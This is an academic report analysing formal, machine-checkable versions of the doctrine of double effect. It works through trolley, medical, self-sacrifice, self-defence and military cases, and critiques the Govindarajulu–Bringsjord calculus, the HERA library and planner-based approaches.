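In medicine, the person harmed is usually also the person who benefits. A standard application of the doctrine compares a doctor who gives morphine to relieve a dying patient's pain, foreseeing that it will hasten death, with a doctor who gives it to kill the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a mistake to assume that opioids given for pain tend to hasten death, but the example still shows the distinction the doctrine is meant to draw.

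Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not simulate this case, and the derivation that follows is this report's own working. The axioms, partly in words, are:

```
A1   Holds(in_pain(patient), 0)
A2   happens(action(doctor, inject(patient)), 1)
A3   anyone injected at time t is relieved, and no longer in pain, from t + 1
A4   anyone injected at time t is dead from t + 3
```

The harm is that the patient is dead at time 4. We assume that the axioms list every event and that a state does not hold unless an axiom makes it hold. If we leave out the patient, we remove A1 and A2 but keep the general rules A3 and A4. We can write the benefit in two natural ways.

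If relief is modelled as a state, the benefit is that `relieved(patient)` holds at time 5. Without the injection, nothing makes the patient relieved, so the remaining axioms prove that the patient is not relieved. The death therefore counts as a means, so F4 forbids the drug.

If relief is defined as the absence of pain, the benefit is that `in_pain(patient)` does not hold at time 5. For the death to count as a means, the remaining axioms would have to prove that the patient is in pain. They cannot, because they no longer include the statement that the patient was in pain. The death therefore counts as a side effect, and the drug passes F4.

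The drug, the patient and the doctor are the same in both versions. A general rule that people are relieved exactly when they are not in pain would not solve the problem. The rule would remain after the deletion, but our assumption would then make the patient neither relieved nor in pain, which contradicts the rule.

Timing can also reverse the result. The first version treats the patient as still relieved after dying. If we add a rule that death ends relief, no relief follows the death. A harm can be a means only to a later good, so the death is again a side effect.

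Suppose the other doctor gives a drug that relieves pain only by killing the patient. We replace A3 with a rule that the dead are relieved and feel no pain. In this case the death is the means, but leaving out the patient has the same effect as before.

| | Relief as a state | Relief as the absence of pain | Verdict under the doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug relieves pain and also hastens death | Means | Side effect | Side effect |
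| The drug ends pain only by killing | Means | Side effect | Means |

Each way of writing the benefit gets one case right, but neither distinguishes the two doctors. When the victim and beneficiary are the same person, the test removes the causal connection it is meant to examine. Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test does distinguish the doctors, because it blocks the death but keeps the patient in the scenario. The 2017 definition has to rely on F3b to reject the doctor who kills and permit the other, and F3b works only if someone has recorded the intention.

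F4 would give wrong verdicts under either of two rules for wording benefits. If programmers wrote every benefit as an absence, as in the trolley simulations, where the benefit is that P1 and P2 are not dead, F4 would permit the doctor who kills to end pain. If they wrote every benefit as a state that the treatment starts, F4 would forbid chemotherapy that makes a patient's hair fall out, because the hair loss would count as a means to the cure. Anyone checking a system with this test therefore needs to see the axioms as well as the verdict.

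### The man's body and the man's death

Removing the whole person makes it hard to distinguish the doctors, but it helps with the problem of closeness. The man who pushes P3 could claim that he needs only a heavy body on the track and would be glad if P3 survived. Jonathan Bennett made the same point about the terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to look dead until the enemy surrenders.

In *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, McMahan (1994) calls this the narrow conception of an intended means, on which agents need intend only what they believe is strictly necessary for their ends. If we accept this conception and leave the doctrine unchanged, very few killings violate the doctrine. Philippa Foot suggested that killing the civilians is so close to making them look dead that we must treat the killing as intended. McMahan objects that this would also condemn someone who turns a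 flame-thrower on an attacker intending only to stop him, although followers of Aquinas excuse such a person.

F4 rules out the pusher's excuse without any measure of closeness. Whether we describe the harm as P3's death, his injuries or the trolley's hitting him, the description contains the name P3. We therefore remove the whole man, including his body, and the trolley runs on into P1 and P2. Pereira and Saptawijaya's test, by contrast, permits the push if we describe the harm as his death.

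F4 also rules out the terror bombing in Bennett's example if the axioms name the civilians. Leaving the civilians out removes the enemy's belief that they are dead, because that belief mentions them, and then nothing makes the enemy surrender. The result is the same whether the bomber needed the civilians dead or only needed the enemy to think they were.

Warren Quinn reached a similar result in 1989 by revising the doctrine to distinguish direct from indirect harmful agency. Agency is *direct* when victims are harmed at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something to further his purpose. It is *indirect* when he does not involve them in this way or their involvement does not contribute to the harm. The terror bomber's agency is direct because he intends his bombs to strike the civilians, whether or not he needs them to die.

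Both Quinn's version and F4 test whether the plan uses the person, not whether it needs the harm. But Quinn considers what the agent deliberately does, whereas F4 uses only causal facts. Quinn also allows direct agency if a greater benefit justifies it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. By contrast, an action that fails F4 violates the 2017 definition however great the benefit.

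McMahan tests Quinn's proposal on several cases that are also useful for testing F4. In one, you ask your rich uncle to go out in the rain and close your car windows, and lightning kills him, although the chance was one in a million. In another, you send him out hoping that lightning will kill him so that you inherit his money. In a third, a summons for jury duty restricts the juror's liberty. In the last pair, a passer-by leaves an accident victim without first aid, either because two friends need his organs or because she fears infection from his blood.

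The table gives this report's own results for F4, with the refusal of first aid treated as an action and the lightning included among the axioms.

| Case | Without the victim | F4 | Should the doctrine condemn it, on McMahan's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncle closes the windows | The car gets wet | Fails | No |
| Uncle sent out in the hope that he dies | You inherit nothing | Fails | Yes |
| Jury duty | The court is short of a juror | Fails | No |
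| No first aid, to obtain organs | The friends die | Fails | Yes |
| No first aid, to avoid infection | The passer-by stays healthy | Holds | No |

Asking your uncle an ordinary favour fails F4 because the dry car depends on him and he dies, even though his death does nothing to keep the car dry. The calculus also has no probabilities, so the axioms must either include the lightning or omit it. If we omit it because you could not have expected it, your request passes, but so does the plan to get him killed, unless F2 or F3 excludes that plan.

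Quinn avoids condemning jury duty by restricting his principle to acts that would violate a right even without the intention. McMahan replies that the restricted principle excuses the murderous request as well as the innocent one, since asking someone to close a car window violates no right. It also excuses the passer-by who wants the organs, if the victim has no right to her help. F4 has no such restriction, so it gets both first-aid cases right but wrongly condemns the summons for jury duty.

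### Victims who play another part

Leaving a person out of the axioms also removes his other actions. Suppose the man on the side track is a signalman who unlocked the switch that morning. Without him, the switch is still locked, the agent cannot turn the trolley, and P1 and P2 die. Under F4, his death therefore counts as a means, although the trolley's hitting him does nothing to help them. The doctrine would treat this case the same as the ordinary switch case.

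The opposite error occurs when the victim is the source of the danger. *The Doctrine of Double Effect* (Delaney, 2015) discusses a standard comparison from Catholic teaching, which permits removing a pregnant woman's cancerous uterus, although the foetus will die, but has traditionally forbidden saving a woman in labour by crushing the skull of a foetus that is stuck. H. L. A. Hart asked why the surgeon in the second case could not claim to intend only to remove a blockage.

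The surgeon's defence is even easier under F4. If we leave out the foetus, there is no blockage and the woman lives, so the death counts as a side effect. F4 also permits the hysterectomy, because the operation still removes the cancer. It therefore fails to draw the traditional distinction. Those who reject that distinction may welcome the result, but F4 reaches it only because leaving out the victim also removes the danger. The same happens when the victim is an attacker.

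In another case, which Delaney attributes to Mark Johnston and David Lewis, a bomber drops an enormous bomb on a city. His enemy is watching a screen that shows only explosions, and surrenders on detecting the blast. The blast would have occurred without the civilians, so F4 treats their deaths as a side effect. Yet the bombing looks far more like terror bombing than like an attack on a munitions store. Testing a plan with the victims removed therefore does not fully solve the problem of closeness, because it identifies their harm as a means only when the plan depends on their presence.

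Delaney had earlier tried to condemn this bombing by counting foreseen deaths as part of what the bomber intends whenever they are a strong reason not to act. He later gave this up because civilian deaths are always a strong reason not to bomb, so he would also have to condemn ordinary tactical bombing. He now regards the problem as technically intractable and thinks that some cases require moral judgment.

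In one of his own examples, F4's result depends on how the programmer describes the shot. A soldier must shoot out a switch in a dark room, and a hostage is standing directly in front of it. The soldier listens for the hostage's heartbeat and fires through the heart into the switch. If the axioms describe him as firing at a point in the room, the bullet hits the switch with or without the hostage, so the death counts as a side effect. If they describe him as firing at the hostage's heart, there is no shot without the hostage, so the death counts as a means.

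Elizabeth Anscombe objected that people who use double effect choose a convenient description of what an agent intends. She called this "an absurd device". Chappell (2013), in *What Have I Done?*, quotes her objection and argues that our ordinary, shared understanding of actions determines what someone intends. If I knowingly point a gun at your head and pull the trigger, I intend to kill you, whatever I tell myself.

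F4 partly meets Anscombe's objection. The agent cannot change the result by describing his plan differently, but the programmer still can, as the soldier's case shows. A programmer could sensibly follow Chappell and choose the description most people would give, but F4 does not require this.

### Means in a planning program

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also sketch a different definition, for programs that plan in advance, that doesn't involve removing anyone. In these programs, each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and additions, which hold after it. One effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action adds the other effect.

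This definition works for the pain-relieving drug, because no action in the doctor's plan has the patient's death as a precondition. But it cannot rule out pushing P3, because the push is a single action and the definition applies only to plans with at least two actions.

The definition also does not require the earlier action to contribute to the later one. Suppose an ambulance crew accidentally kills a cyclist, covers the body and drives on to treat a patient. The cyclist's death is a precondition of covering the body, and treating the patient adds the good effect, so the death would count as a means to the treatment. A better version would require a chain of preconditions and additions leading from the harm to the good, including events that the agent does not perform, such as the trolley's stopping.

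### Triple effect and the loop

Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect distinguishes relying on a harm from intending it, whereas F4 treats them as the same. In her example, a host wants to give a party so that everyone can have fun, but would not give it if she had to clean up alone. She goes ahead because she expects her guests to feel indebted and help her clean up, but she does not give the party *in order to* make them feel indebted.

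The loop case has the same structure. Turning the trolley removes the original threat to the people on the main track but creates a new one, because the trolley will come round the loop and reach them unless it hits the man there. According to Kamm, the bystander can turn the trolley because the man will stop it, without turning it in order to hit him. In the footbridge case, no earlier step removes the original threat. The agent pushes the man so that the trolley will hit him, and therefore intends the collision.

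Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite the loop as the kind of case that triple effect was meant to explain, and claim that their definition "subsumes" it through the condition on means. They did not simulate the loop, but we can adapt their switch case. Suppose the side track loops back, so that the trolley would reach P1 at time 10 if it did not hit P3 at time 6. If we leave out P3, the agent still turns the trolley, but it goes round the loop and kills P1. P3's death is therefore a means to P1's survival, so F4 forbids turning the trolley, even though triple effect permits it.

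The definition permits turning the trolley only if the horizon ends before time 10. Up to time 9, P1 is alive whether or not P3 is on the track, so F4 holds, and the other conditions hold as they do in the ordinary switch case. This matches Kamm's verdict, but only because the short horizon leaves out the new threat.

The loop case shows that the claim is false if "subsumes" means that the definition permits everything that triple effect permits. A weaker claim, that every action meeting the 2017 definition also satisfies triple effect, is roughly true, because F3b rejects harms that the agent provably intends and F4 rejects further actions. But this makes the definition stricter than triple effect, and a stricter definition cannot explain why 56% of Hauser and colleagues' respondents permitted Ned's action. The paper's abstract lists triple effect among "increasingly stronger versions of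 the principle", although triple effect is the more permissive doctrine in the loop case.

Dropping F4 and relying on F3b to exclude intended harm would permit turning the trolley in the loop case, as triple effect does, but it would also permit the push, because the only intention recorded there is to save P1 and P2. Adding a rule that agents intend whatever their plans require would forbid the push, but it would also forbid turning the trolley in the loop case, because that plan requires the collision too. Kamm's distinction depends on an agent's reason for acting, and the calculus has no rule for deriving that reason from the causal facts.

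## Counterfactuals, self-sacrifice, uncertainty and self-defence, 2017 to 2022

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord knew that their 2017 definition was incomplete. It omitted a fifth condition, forbade people to sacrifice themselves for others, and could not represent degrees of belief. Over the next five years they and their colleagues worked on all three problems and also applied double effect to the shooting of an armed attacker.

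### The missing fifth condition

The fifth condition applies to actions with bad effects. It requires that the agent would rather the situation were different, so that he did not have to act. The authors then add, "That is, the action is unavoidable", but this is a separate requirement. A commander might sincerely wish that he did not have to bomb a factory, yet cause avoidable deaths by bombing it at noon when a night raid would kill fewer civilians. Another commander might enjoy the raid even though no other way to destroy the factory would do less harm.

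Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, refer readers to the philosopher Haig Khatchadourian for a justification of the condition. But Khatchadourian (1988), in *Is the Principle of Double Effect Morally Acceptable?*, requires only that the harm be unavoidable and sets no condition on the agent's wishes. The act must be "absolutely necessary" for the good, on the best evidence available to the agent, with no practicable and less harmful way to achieve it.

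The 2017 definition needs a requirement like this. If the switch had another setting that sent the trolley onto an empty siding, an agent who knew this but still turned the trolley towards P3 would meet F1 to F4, just as he does in the ordinary switch case. Even if F2 compares turning the trolley towards P3 with doing nothing, it doesn't compare it with using the empty siding.

Khatchadourian proposed his condition in arguing against double effect. He thought that the doctrine permits needless harm without the condition, but that adding it makes the agent's intention irrelevant. If the only choices are to save a pregnant woman by abortion or to save the foetus by letting the pregnancy continue, an agent who follows the doctrine will save whichever life he thinks is the greater good, as a consequentialist would.

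The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second does not hold for every case. Necessity and proportionality together would permit pushing the man off the footbridge, because it is the only way to save the five and five lives outweigh one. F4, the condition on means, still forbids it, so adding a necessity condition to the 2017 definition would not make F4 redundant.

Khatchadourian also considers a weaker condition, under which the agent must choose the least harmful action that would achieve the good. This would be fairly easy to add to the trolley program, which already simulates the effects of each action.

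The group gave more than one reason for leaving out the fifth condition. Their 2019 work on self-sacrifice noted that standard treatments of double effect usually exclude it. In 2021, Bringsjord and colleagues called it "quite difficult" to formalise and left it for future work. Yet Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had already published a formal version of the condition in October 2017.

### What the agent would do in another situation

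That version is in their companion paper on counterfactuals. Unlike Pereira and Saptawijaya, who used counterfactuals to identify means, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use them to express reluctance. They write "if φ were true, ψ would be true" as φ ↪ ψ, and define it as follows:

```
Γ ⊢ φ ↪ ψ     if and only if

    φ contradicts itself,  or
    some subset Γ' of Γ is consistent with φ,
        and Γ' together with φ proves ψ
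```

Suppose Γ contains the statements that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. To evaluate "if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human", we drop the statement that he is human, keep the rule that all humans are mortal, and add that he is not mortal. It follows that he is not human, so the counterfactual is provable. For a counterfactual that an agent believes, we choose the subset of statements to keep from the agent's beliefs.

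Govindarajulu and Bringsjord divide the fifth condition into two parts. Let θ stand for "the agent is in a different situation, where he can do something that is not forbidden and has no bad effects", and let α be the action that double effect permits. In slightly simplified notation, the two parts are:

```
C5a    D(a, t, θ)
C5b    B(a, t,  θ ↪ not happens(action(a, α), t + 1))
```

The agent must desire to be in the other situation, and must believe that if he were in it he would not perform α. These formulas capture the requirement of reluctance but not Khatchadourian's requirement of necessity. Neither requires that the agent's *actual* situation lack a harmless alternative, so they do not exclude the man who ignores the empty siding.

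They may not capture much reluctance either. Both parts follow from axioms describing the situations and from common knowledge about how agents behave, including the assumption that an agent outside a dilemma will perform an action with only good effects. This assumption is about agents in general, so it would give the same result for the man who turns the trolley because he hates P3.

The definition of the counterfactual has a more basic problem, because it lets us choose *any* subset that is consistent with φ. In the Socrates example, we could instead keep the statement that he is human and drop the rule that humans are mortal. This means we can also prove, from the same two premises, "if Socrates were not mortal, he would be human", the opposite of the result above.

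This also refutes the authors' claim that, in their system, φ ↪ ψ₁ and φ ↪ ψ₂ together yield φ ↪ (ψ₁ and ψ₂). In the Socrates example, the claim would imply that if Socrates were not mortal, he would be both human and not human. The definition rules that out, since no consistent set proves a contradiction.

The same freedom weakens C5b. Suppose the bystander's beliefs include the statement that he is about to turn the trolley. If we keep that statement and drop the axioms about which actions each situation allows, we can prove that he would turn the trolley even in the harmless situation. C5b still holds, because we can prove from a different subset of his beliefs that he would not. A usable version would need a rule for choosing which beliefs to keep.

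Finding a suitable subset can also take a long time. A set of 39 statements, the size of Γ in the switch case, has about 550 billion subsets. The program can skip many of them. For example, once it finds that a large subset is consistent with φ, it does not need to check the smaller subsets within it. Proving C5a took about 0.8 seconds and C5b about 8.4 seconds, twice as long as the entire earlier run with both trolley cases.

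Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also built a data set of 16 problems, each with 2 to 15 premises. For each problem, they chose a statement φ that can be disproved from the premises and formed three conditionals from it. The first is a counterfactual that should be provable. The second is an ordinary "if φ, then a contradiction", which is provable simply because φ is false. The third is the counterfactual version of the second and should not be provable.

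| Conditional | Mean time | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible counterfactual | 2.50 s | 0.45 s | 11.14 s |
| Ordinary conditional with an absurd conclusion | 0.17 s | 0.09 s | 0.34 s |
| Counterfactual with an absurd conclusion | 19.7 s | 1.93 s | 120.67 s |

The times in the last row are long mainly because the program often searched until it reached a time limit. The results show that the method is practical for small problems and does not treat every counterfactual with a false antecedent as true. They don't test whether the method agrees with people's judgments, because the researchers' own theory determines the right answers. The researchers planned to collect human judgments later. A data set that paired each counterfactual with its opposite would have revealed the problem in the Socrates example.

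### Throwing oneself in front of the trolley

The traditional conditions make no exception for harm to the agent himself, and neither does the 2017 definition. Suppose that in the push case the agent jumps onto position 3 of the main track instead of pushing P3. The trolley hits him at time 3 and stops. Removing the axioms that name the agent removes the jump, and the trolley then kills P1 and P2. His death therefore counts as a means and F4 fails, as it does when he pushes P3.

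Most people see a large difference between sacrificing oneself and sacrificing someone else. In 2015, Sachdeva and others reported three studies of such choices. In the first, participants approved of self-sacrifice more than of directly harming another person to achieve the same result. The other two suggested that participants were responding to something special about self-sacrifice, not just to the agent's suffering a loss. Approving of an act is not quite the same as judging it permissible, but a principle that forbids both acts equally describes these judgments poorly.

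Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and other colleagues therefore amended the definition in 2019. The informal version that Govindarajulu and colleagues give makes two changes:

- The agent may use a harm as a means if he *knows* that the bad effects fall only on himself.
- The first two conditions now depend on the agent's beliefs. He must believe that the action is not forbidden and that its net utility exceeds the threshold.

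The first change permits the jump but still forbids pushing P3. The group had tested the amended definition only in software and was working on physical simulations that could also stage simple trolley problems.

However, the exception applies only when *all* the bad effects fall on the agent. Suppose he knows that the sudden stop will also bruise a passenger on the trolley. Double effect would normally allow the bruise as a minor side effect, but here it makes the agent lose the exception, so his own death again counts as a forbidden means. It would be better to exempt each harm to the agent individually and apply the ordinary test to the other harms.

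The amendment also leaves F3b unchanged, so the agent still may not intend any bad effect. On the traditional view, anyone who knowingly uses a harm as a means intends it, so the jumper would still violate the doctrine. His act satisfies the amended definition only because the calculus has no rule that agents intend their means. If someone added such a rule to deal with the terror bomber, F3b would need the same exception as F4.

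The second change helps an agent who makes a reasonable mistake about the facts. A bystander who turns the trolley to save two people complies even if, unknown to him, its brakes would have stopped it in time. But it also helps an agent whose moral beliefs are wrong. Someone who sincerely believes that nothing forbids bombing civilians now meets the first condition. This makes sense for deciding whether to blame the agent, but not for deciding what a robot may do.

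### Knowing that the victim is oneself

The exception for self-sacrifice requires the agent to know that it is sacrificing itself. Suppose a robot controlling a crane remotely sees on a screen that it can stop a runaway trolley by dropping unit 7 in front of it. The robot is unit 7 but does not know this. It knows that only unit 7 will suffer, and it decides to sacrifice what it believes is another robot.

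The robot's action would destroy only the robot, but this is not self-sacrifice, because the robot does not know that it is unit 7. The action would still qualify for the exception if the robot only had to know that unit 7 alone will suffer, and in fact be unit 7. The exception should apply only if the robot knows something it would express as "the harm will fall only on *me*". Philosophers call such attitudes *de se*, from the Latin for "about oneself".

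A more informative name would not solve the problem, because the robot could know the full serial number, position and history of a robot without realising that it is that robot. Govindarajulu and colleagues therefore list *de se* operators among the requirements for a logic of ethics. But the small fragment of the calculus for which they give a proof algorithm does not include these operators, so the algorithm cannot check the exception.

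### Degrees of belief

In all these examples, agents either believe something or do not. *Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) introduced five levels of belief, adapted from Roderick Chisholm's theory of knowledge. One reason was that many people have trouble understanding numerical probabilities, so a system that has to justify itself to its users might do better with levels described in words.

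| Level | Name | What it means for an agent to hold a belief at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | Suspending judgment is not more reasonable than believing it |
| 2 | Some presumption in favour | Believing it is more reasonable than believing the opposite |
| 3 | Beyond reasonable doubt | Believing it is more reasonable than suspending judgment |
| 4 | Evident | It is beyond reasonable doubt, and anything more reasonable is certain |
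| 5 | Certain | It is beyond reasonable doubt, and nothing is more reasonable |

Chisholm left "more reasonable" undefined. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define it in three ways, depending on what information is available. If the two statements being compared both have probabilities, the more probable one is more reasonable. If they don't, but both are provable, the one with the easier proof is more reasonable. Otherwise, the more reasonable statement is the one we could prove with smaller changes to Γ.

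They illustrate the last method with a murder. Alice owned a gun at one time, and whoever owned it later is the killer. A detective can conclude that Alice did it by assuming only that she kept the gun, but concluding that Bob did it requires a more complicated assumption, such as that she sold it to him. There is therefore some presumption that Alice is the killer.

A conclusion has the same level as the weakest belief used to derive it. The agent can combine beliefs only if their levels differ by no more than two, although a programmer can change this limit. In this example of my own, a bystander looks at the side track through fog:

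```
level 5    anyone on the side track will die if the trolley turns
level 3    somebody is on the side track

gives

level 3    somebody will die if the trolley turns
```

The two premises are two levels apart, so the inference is allowed. If the fog thickens and the second belief falls to level 2, they are three levels apart and the bystander can no longer draw the conclusion. He still thinks it more reasonable to believe that somebody is there than that nobody is, and he is certain what the trolley would do, but he does not foresee a death at any level. If proportionality depends on his beliefs, as in the amended definition, he can leave that death out of the calculation.

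Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the limit to solve the lottery paradox. An agent knows that one of a trillion tickets will win, but he can reasonably believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which contradicts what he knows. On their solution, he believes at level 5 that some ticket will win and only at level 2 that none will. These levels are too far apart for him to combine the two beliefs, so he never derives the contradiction.

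This solution conflicts with the same paper's theorem that an agent who believes something at one level also believes it at every lower level. If he is certain that some ticket will win, he also believes it at level 2. He can then combine this with his level 2 belief that no ticket will win to derive the contradiction again.

We could prevent this by requiring agents to use each belief only at its highest level. Then the agent could never conclude that no ticket will win, because that step combines level 2 beliefs about individual tickets with certain knowledge of which tickets exist. This solves the paradox, although not in the way the paper describes, but it also means the bystander in thick fog foresees nothing. If we let agents use beliefs at lower levels, the bystander can foresee the death at level 2, but the lottery paradox returns.

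The levels are also too coarse for many decisions about risk. The lottery argument puts "this ticket will lose" at level 2 because losing is more probable than winning. By the same reasoning, "this bomb will kill civilians" is at level 2 whether its probability is 51% or 99%. A proportionality condition should usually treat these two cases very differently.

### A hospital and four reports

Michael Giancola, who worked with the group on several later papers about uncertainty, helped extend the system to agents that receive conflicting reports. Bringsjord and colleagues apply it to a military squad deciding whether to destroy an old hospital. Terrorists may be using the building to plan an attack, but civilians may be inside. An adjudicator program receives reports from drones and a radar and must decide whether destroying the building complies with double effect.

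The paper treats the other conditions as settled and considers only proportionality. Belief now has four levels, which depend on what other agents believe. At level 1, the adjudicator believes that at least one other agent believes the statement, and at level 4 it believes that every agent does. Levels 2 and 3 compare support for the statement with support for its negation and with suspended judgment.

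| Time | New report | Is proportionality met, according to this report? | Adjudicator's belief that it is *not* met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A high-altitude drone detects nobody | No | Level 3 |
| 2 | A faulty low-altitude drone detects someone both inside and not inside | No judgment | Level 2 |
| 3 | A radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | Yes | Level 1 |
| 4 | The repaired low-altitude drone finds that they are civilians with a car engine | No | Level 3 |

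At the end, the adjudicator believes at level 3 that the proportionality condition fails, so destroying the building does not comply with the doctrine. This is the right verdict given the last report, but the reasoning is fragile because it depends on a mistaken report. Two reports count against the bombing and one counts for it, but one of the two against is from the high-altitude drone, which found nobody in a building with two people inside. Without that report, the other two would be tied, even though the repaired drone had a better view than the radar.

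Bringsjord and colleagues explain that a statement is more reasonable when more agents believe it, but their formal definition requires only that at least one agent supports the statement if any agents support the alternative. Taken literally, the definition does not depend on the number of reports, so one report on each side gives the same result as one report against a thousand.

The researchers respond to a similar worry by pointing out that their agents supply arguments as well as conclusions, so the adjudicator can prefer the stronger argument. Comparing arguments would be a better way to decide between the radar and the repaired drone, but the levels in the hospital example depend only on which agents hold which beliefs. The group has also developed a fuller version of the calculus with degrees of belief. In another of its examples, an AI works out that an aircraft can land on the Hudson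 River.

### Locking a gun

Bringsjord and colleagues propose putting an AI in guns to lock them whenever firing would be unethical. They describe how such a system might have stopped the mass shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. In their scenario, the AI locks the attacker's rifle in the car park. If he then attacks people with a knife, the police can still fire their own guns, because double effect permits them to kill him to save others.

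The authors base the prohibition on killing on the idea that a dead person can no longer achieve any of his goals. They therefore define what it means for *x* to prevent *y* from achieving a goal *g* by an action *a*. There are four parts:

1. *x* knows that *y* desires *g* and intends to achieve it.
2. *x* knows that *y* intends an action that will achieve *g* unless *x* does something to block it.
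3. *x* knows that performing *a* will block *g*.
4. *x* performs *a*.

Another rule forbids preventing a person from achieving a goal unless double effect permits it. The group ran two simulations on a laptop. In the first, an attacker is about to shoot innocent people. ShadowProver proved in less than a second that the AI must lock his gun. In the second, shooting the attacker will save four police officers. ShadowProver proved in three seconds that the AI must not lock the gun aimed at him.

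The definition of prevention fits killing badly. Someone who beats you at chess knows that you want to win, knows what you intend to do, and deliberately blocks it. He meets all four parts of the definition, so the rule forbids him to win unless double effect permits it. A man who fires into a crowd of strangers without knowing their goals or plans fails the first two parts, so the rule does not forbid him to shoot. In the simulation, the programmer must have given the attacker knowledge of his victims' goals.

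The rule also risks circularity. An action that prevents someone's goal is forbidden unless it complies with double effect, but to comply it must satisfy F1, which requires that it not be forbidden. Two answers are therefore consistent. If we assume that shooting the attacker is forbidden, it fails F1 and remains forbidden. If we assume that it is not forbidden and it meets the other conditions, it complies and remains permitted. The program presumably avoids this by checking F1 against a separate list of forbidden actions.

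### Why the attacker's death counts as a side effect

Aquinas excused killing in self-defence on the grounds that the defender does not intend the death. The 2017 definition can reach the same verdict for a quite different reason. Bringsjord and colleagues do not give the derivation for F4, so the following is this report's own working, with one endangered officer instead of four:

```
A1   Holds(aiming_at(attacker, officer), 0)
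A2   happens(action(colleague, shoot(attacker)), 1)
A3   anyone shot at time t is dead from t + 1
A4   anyone still alive and aiming at a person at time 2
     shoots that person at time 2
```

The attacker is dead from time 2, so he never fires, and the officer is alive at time 3. To apply F4, we leave out every axiom that names the attacker. This removes A1, his threat, and A2, the shot that kills him. Nobody is then aiming at the officer, so we cannot prove that the officer dies. The attacker's death therefore counts as a side effect, and F4 holds.

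Yet the purpose of shooting the attacker is to stop him. Pereira and Saptawijaya's test gives the opposite result. If only the attacker's death is blocked, he is still aiming at time 2 and kills the officer, so the attacker's death is a means and double effect forbids the shot.

F4 permits killing an attacker in defence of others, which most people accept, but the derivation does not depend on the attacker's guilt. Suppose a man unknowingly carries a fatal infection that will spread to two other people, and someone kills him to protect them. If we leave him out of the axioms, there is no infection and the other two survive. His death therefore counts as a side effect, and F4 permits killing an innocent man because he is dangerous.

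Quinn's theory helps explain this result. He divided direct harmful agency into two kinds. An agent acts *opportunistically* when he benefits from the victim's presence, as the man on the footbridge benefits from having a heavy body to push. He acts *eliminatively* when the victim is an obstacle or threat that he wants to remove. Quinn thought opportunistic harm was harder to justify than eliminative harm, but because both are direct, both need more justification than harm caused as a side effect.

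| Case | Quinn's classification | If the victim had never been there | F4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley towards P3 | Indirect | P1 and P2 would still survive | Holds |
| Pushing P3 | Direct, opportunistic | P1 and P2 would die | Fails |
| Shooting the attacker | Direct, eliminative | The officer would be safe | Holds |
| Killing the infected man | Direct, eliminative | The other two would be safe | Holds |

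F4 detects opportunistic harm because that is the kind of harm that cannot help the agent when the victim is absent, but it treats eliminative harm like an ordinary side effect. A programmer could forbid killing the infected man under F1 only by writing a rule that distinguishes him from the attacker, for instance by whether the person is violating somebody's rights. Double effect would then contribute little to the decision.

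The gun-locking system also makes the missing necessity condition more important. Suppose the AI could save the officer by locking the attacker's rifle, but a colleague shoots the attacker instead. The shot has a better result than doing nothing, so F2 holds, and F4 holds as before. If nothing else forbids the shot and nobody can prove that the colleague intends the death, the killing complies. Aquinas would have condemned it as more violence than the defence required, and it also fails Khatchadourian's condition. If the colleague wished he were somewhere else, the fifth condition as formalised in 2017 would not rule it out.

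## Other ways of checking double effect by machine since 2017

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not expect every engineer to build on their calculus, so they also sketched how double effect might apply to two common kinds of program. Other researchers have since used causal models, planners and simple rules about facts to check the doctrine. None of these methods has operators for knowledge or belief.

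### Planners and reward maximisers

A STRIPS-style planner receives a goal and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that we can read the planner's intentions directly from its goal. If we also rank its actions from forbidden to obligatory, the planner meets their gray-box requirement that a system expose its intentions and prohibitions, and only a definition of means is still missing.

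Their definition counts a harm as a means if it is a precondition of one action and a later action adds the good effect. It therefore wrongly counts the cyclist's death as a means in the ambulance example, where the crew covers the body before treating the patient. If the crew treats the patient first, the definition no longer counts the death as a means.

The definition also misses some obvious cases. Suppose a surgeon kills a healthy person and uses his organs to save five others:

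```
kill(donor)          adds    dead(donor)
transplant(donor)    needs   dead(donor)
                     adds    saved(five)
```

The death is a precondition of the transplant, which is also the action that adds the good effect. No earlier action requires the death, so the death counts as a side effect. If the programmer splits the transplant into removing the organs and implanting them, the death becomes a precondition of the removal and counts as a means. We could correct the definition by allowing the same action to require the harm and add the good effect, but the definition would still give the wrong answer about the cyclist.

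The other sketch concerns partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. These model an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world, is unsure what its actions will do, and tries to maximise its reward. States normally have no internal structure, so we cannot separate what is good in a state from what is bad. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest describing each state with variables, such as whether P1 is alive, and adding up the utilities of the variables' values. The designer would also specify goal states, which would supply the agent's intentions.

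A goal specified as a complete state includes side effects as well as aims. Suppose the designer of a trolley program sets its goal as the best state it can reach, in which P1 and P2 are alive and P3 is dead. P3's death then counts as intended, so even turning the trolley fails F3b. The designer could avoid this by specifying only the variables that matter to the goal.

The POMDP sketch does not define "means" or explain how to apply conditions about provability to an agent that has only probabilities. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) addresses a different gap, the lack of a measure of intention in such environments. It proposes an "intention quotient" for assessing an agent's intention at a single state of the world.

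### HERA's causal models

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, present a software library that judges actions by several ethical principles, including double effect. The programmer lists the possible actions and their consequences, writes equations for what causes what, and assigns utilities. As in Bentzen's 2016 version, each action also has a set of intentions. The switch case looks like this:

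```
a1   throw the switch        intends a1 and not c2
c1   the one person dies     c1 := a1         utility -1
c2   the five die            c2 := not a1     utility -5
```

The survival of the one has a utility of 1, and the survival of the five has a utility of 5.

HERA uses a but-for test of causation. One event causes another if both happen and, when we force the first to be false and recalculate the model, the second no longer happens. An action complies with double effect if it meets five conditions:

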